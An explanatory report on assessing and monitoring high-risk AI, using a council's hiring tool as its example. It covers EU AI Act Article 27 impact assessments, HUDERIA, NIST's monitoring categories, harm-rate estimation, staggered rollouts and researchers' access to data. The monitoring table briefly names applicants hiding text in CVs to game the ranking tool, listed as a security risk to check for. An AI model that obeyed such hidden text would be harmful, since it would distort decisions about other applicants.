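The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* inserts this definition into the text of the article. But Article 27 has no scale for either probability or severity. Suppose the tool wrongly denies an interview to 0.5% of applicants. An assessor could honestly rate this harm "unlikely", because the probability for any one applicant is low, or "certain", because with 12,000 applications a year it will happen about 60 times.

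How to rate severity is just as unsettled. An assessor might consider a lost interview minor because the applicant can apply elsewhere, or serious because the next employer may use the same tool.

The Commission's draft template, published on 16 November 2026, is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Its questions guide organisations through the article's requirements. Organisations will have to use the final version and send the results to a national regulator. The Commission invited organisations to try the draft on one of their own systems. It could learn more by also asking several of them to assess the same hiring tool, since widely different ratings would show that the questions needed work.

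### HUDERIA and other rating methods

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own method, *HUDERIA*, which covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe’s Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA Methodology* dates the method's adoption to 28 November 2024 and describes it as non-binding.

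HUDERIA has four parts. Assessors start with a context-based risk analysis, collecting information about the system's setting, design and use to identify possible risks. They then consult people the system may affect. For the council, this might reveal that parents returning to work describe career breaks in ways the tool misreads. Next, the assessors examine the risks in more detail, considering how grave and probable a harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether it could be reversed, but they still have to decide what counts as grave or probable. Finally, they write a plan to reduce the risks.

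In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) presents a more specific method for researchers seeking EU funding and describes it as aligned with the AI Act, though the note is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that assessors rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on the likelihood of harm, the number of people it could reach, its gravity and how hard it would be to remedy. The method doesn't use numerical scores or average across rights, so the council couldn't use good privacy protection to offset discrimination. Catalonia's data protection authority has also released a free program in which assessors rate four risk indicators for each right, according to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*.

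These scales make assessments look more alike, but two assessors can still mean different things by "high". Measuring the tool's effects would help more. For example, the council could run the tool on 500 pairs of applications that differ only in whether they include a career break, and report how far the break lowers the ranking. Assessors without such evidence should state that their rating is a guess.

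### Whether assessments change decisions

There is little evidence on whether impact assessments change what organisations do, and the effects of the Article 27 duty won't be visible until after it begins. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, users and experts and found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. The interviews covered employment, among other fields (Riehle, 2026, *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*). They provide evidence of how well organisations can carry out assessments, but not of whether a completed assessment ever stopped or altered a project.

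EU law already requires data-protection assessments for risky uses of personal data. Mantelero's note, as Rijo reports, finds that these assessments pay limited attention to other rights. The 2026 amendments let organisations copy relevant parts of them into the new fundamental rights assessment, which avoids duplicated work but could carry over the same gaps. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, also warns of a strong temptation to reduce the fundamental rights assessment to a checklist.

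A simple study could test whether assessments change what organisations do. Before the assessment, organisations would record their plans, and researchers would later compare these with what the organisations did. Randomly choosing which organisations assess first would show whether the plans would have changed anyway.

### Six kinds of monitoring

An assessment predicts effects, so someone has to check the predictions after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST's report AI 800-4, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It sorts monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the hiring tool.

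| Category | Question for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still rank sensibly after an update? |
| Operational | Does it process every application before the deadline? |
| Human factors | Do recruiters ever overrule it? |
| Security | Can applicants raise their rank by hiding text in a CV? |
| Compliance | Does the council follow employment and data-protection law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do the same people lose out at every employer that uses it? |

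The categories are a useful checklist, but they don't specify what to measure. Workshop participants complained of a lack of trusted standards, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

The council also has few correct answers to check the tool's rankings against, because it can see how well the people it hired do their jobs but not how well the people it rejected would have done. It could learn something by interviewing a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants. This would also test the tool more fairly than asking recruiters whether they agree with a ranking they have already seen.

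Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. For large-scale impacts, they found no settled measures of benefit to people, and incident reports can miss a harm that affects thousands of people slightly. Models with downloadable weights are even harder to monitor, since there may be no central organisation that can observe their use. The NIST report excludes broader social and economic trends from its scope, so there is still a gap in measuring societal outcomes, which NIST identified in 2024.

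### Where the data come from

Each source of monitoring data misses some people or some harms.

| Source | What it can show | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| User complaints | Problems that nobody anticipated | Satisfied users stay silent, and so do people who don't know the system harmed them |
| Incident databases | Kinds of harm that have occurred | Newsworthy cases dominate, and each database has its own criteria |
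| Company analyses of usage logs | What large numbers of people do with a system | The company chooses what to publish, and the logs omit non-users |
| Surveys | Experiences outside the system, including those of non-users | People misremember, and those who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Official statistics | Changes across a whole population | They arrive late and seldom record which AI system someone encountered |

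Complaints are an especially weak way to monitor a hiring tool, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the tool ranked her too low or the other candidates were better. Automatic pop-up surveys don't reach applicants, who never see the tool. One workshop participant also expected users to ignore such surveys unless they were unhappy.

Usage logs are much larger but also have limits. Anthropic's Clio, for example, finds patterns in how people use its Claude models. Its developers acknowledge that it can't establish what users intend or directly observe the full effects on society, and that its findings may not apply to other companies' systems. A log might show that a recruiter asked for a shortlist, but not what happened to the people left off it. To study harms that build up through repeated use, researchers would also need to link a person's logs with later measurements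 of that person.

Surveys and official statistics can cover people outside the system. A council that uses an AI hiring tool could survey all applicants, including those it rejected, and compare its workforce with census figures. But a change in the workforce might have nothing to do with the tool.

### Why 50 incidents mean little

Suppose a database contains 50 reports of harm from a chatbot. To turn this into a rate, a researcher needs the number of uses and the share of harms that people report:

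harm rate = reports ÷ (share of harms reported × number of uses)

The table gives three invented cases with the same 50 reports.

| Number of uses | Share of harms reported | Estimated harms | Harms per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 100 million | 50% | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 50,000 | 500 |

The highest rate is 500 times the lowest. Trends in the number of reports can also mislead. If reports double to 100 while use grows fourfold, and the share of harms that people report stays the same, the rate of harm per use has halved.

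The company usually knows the number of uses, but nobody knows the share of harms that are reported. Comparing two independent sources can provide an estimate. For example, if complaints identify 50 cases, a separate survey identifies 40, and ten appear in both, then complaints captured a quarter of the survey cases (10 ÷ 40). Applying that share to all harms gives a total of about 200 (50 ÷ 0.25). The true total is higher if serious cases are more likely to appear in both sources, as seems probable.

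### Finding causes after release

Even a reliable harm rate doesn't show what would have happened without the system. A staggered rollout, which Paskov and colleagues suggested for ordinary products, can provide that comparison.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) used this method in *Generative AI at Work*. A company gradually gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant that suggested replies, and the researchers analysed data on 5,172 of them. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced staff gained most, while the most skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers, who weren't using the assistant themselves, also became more polite and asked for a manager less often. The company did not randomise the order of the rollout, so the result depends on the usual difference-in-differences assumption that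 staff with and without access would otherwise have followed similar trends.

The council could avoid that assumption by introducing its tool in departments in random order. Suppose the share of interviews going to people with career breaks falls from 20% to 14% in the first departments and from 20% to 18% in those still waiting for it. The tool's estimated effect is then a fall of 4 percentage points. But rejected applicants may apply to the waiting departments instead and raise the share there, which would exaggerate the effect. Comparing whole cities would reduce this problem, and would be necessary to detect what happens when every local employer adopts the same tool.

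In a natural experiment, an outside event creates the comparison. Italy's data protection authority took action against ChatGPT in spring 2023, and OpenAI blocked access there for about four weeks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the block began, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Some Italians could get around the block, which would make its measured effect smaller, and four weeks is too short to show lasting changes in skill.

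### Who can see the data

AI companies hold the usage logs, while employers, hospitals and schools hold most of the data on outcomes. Researchers often need both, but current EU law gives access mainly to public authorities. Under the 2026 amendments, as Future of Life Institute reproduces them, the Commission's AI Office can order companies it supervises to provide access to their systems, and can appoint independent experts to help. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market regulator. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. Academics with no official appointment can't use the authorities' powers.

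Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. This covers an AI product only if it belongs to a service that the European Commission has designated as very large, so it wouldn't cover a council's hiring tool. Researchers can also ask people to donate their own chat records, but volunteers may differ from other users.

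Checking for discrimination requires especially sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities. The 2026 amendments let organisations that use high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete it afterwards and may not give other parties access to it. The council could therefore check its own tool but couldn't give the records to a university under this rule. It could instead run the university's analysis code itself and publish the totals, provided they are large enough to hide individuals.
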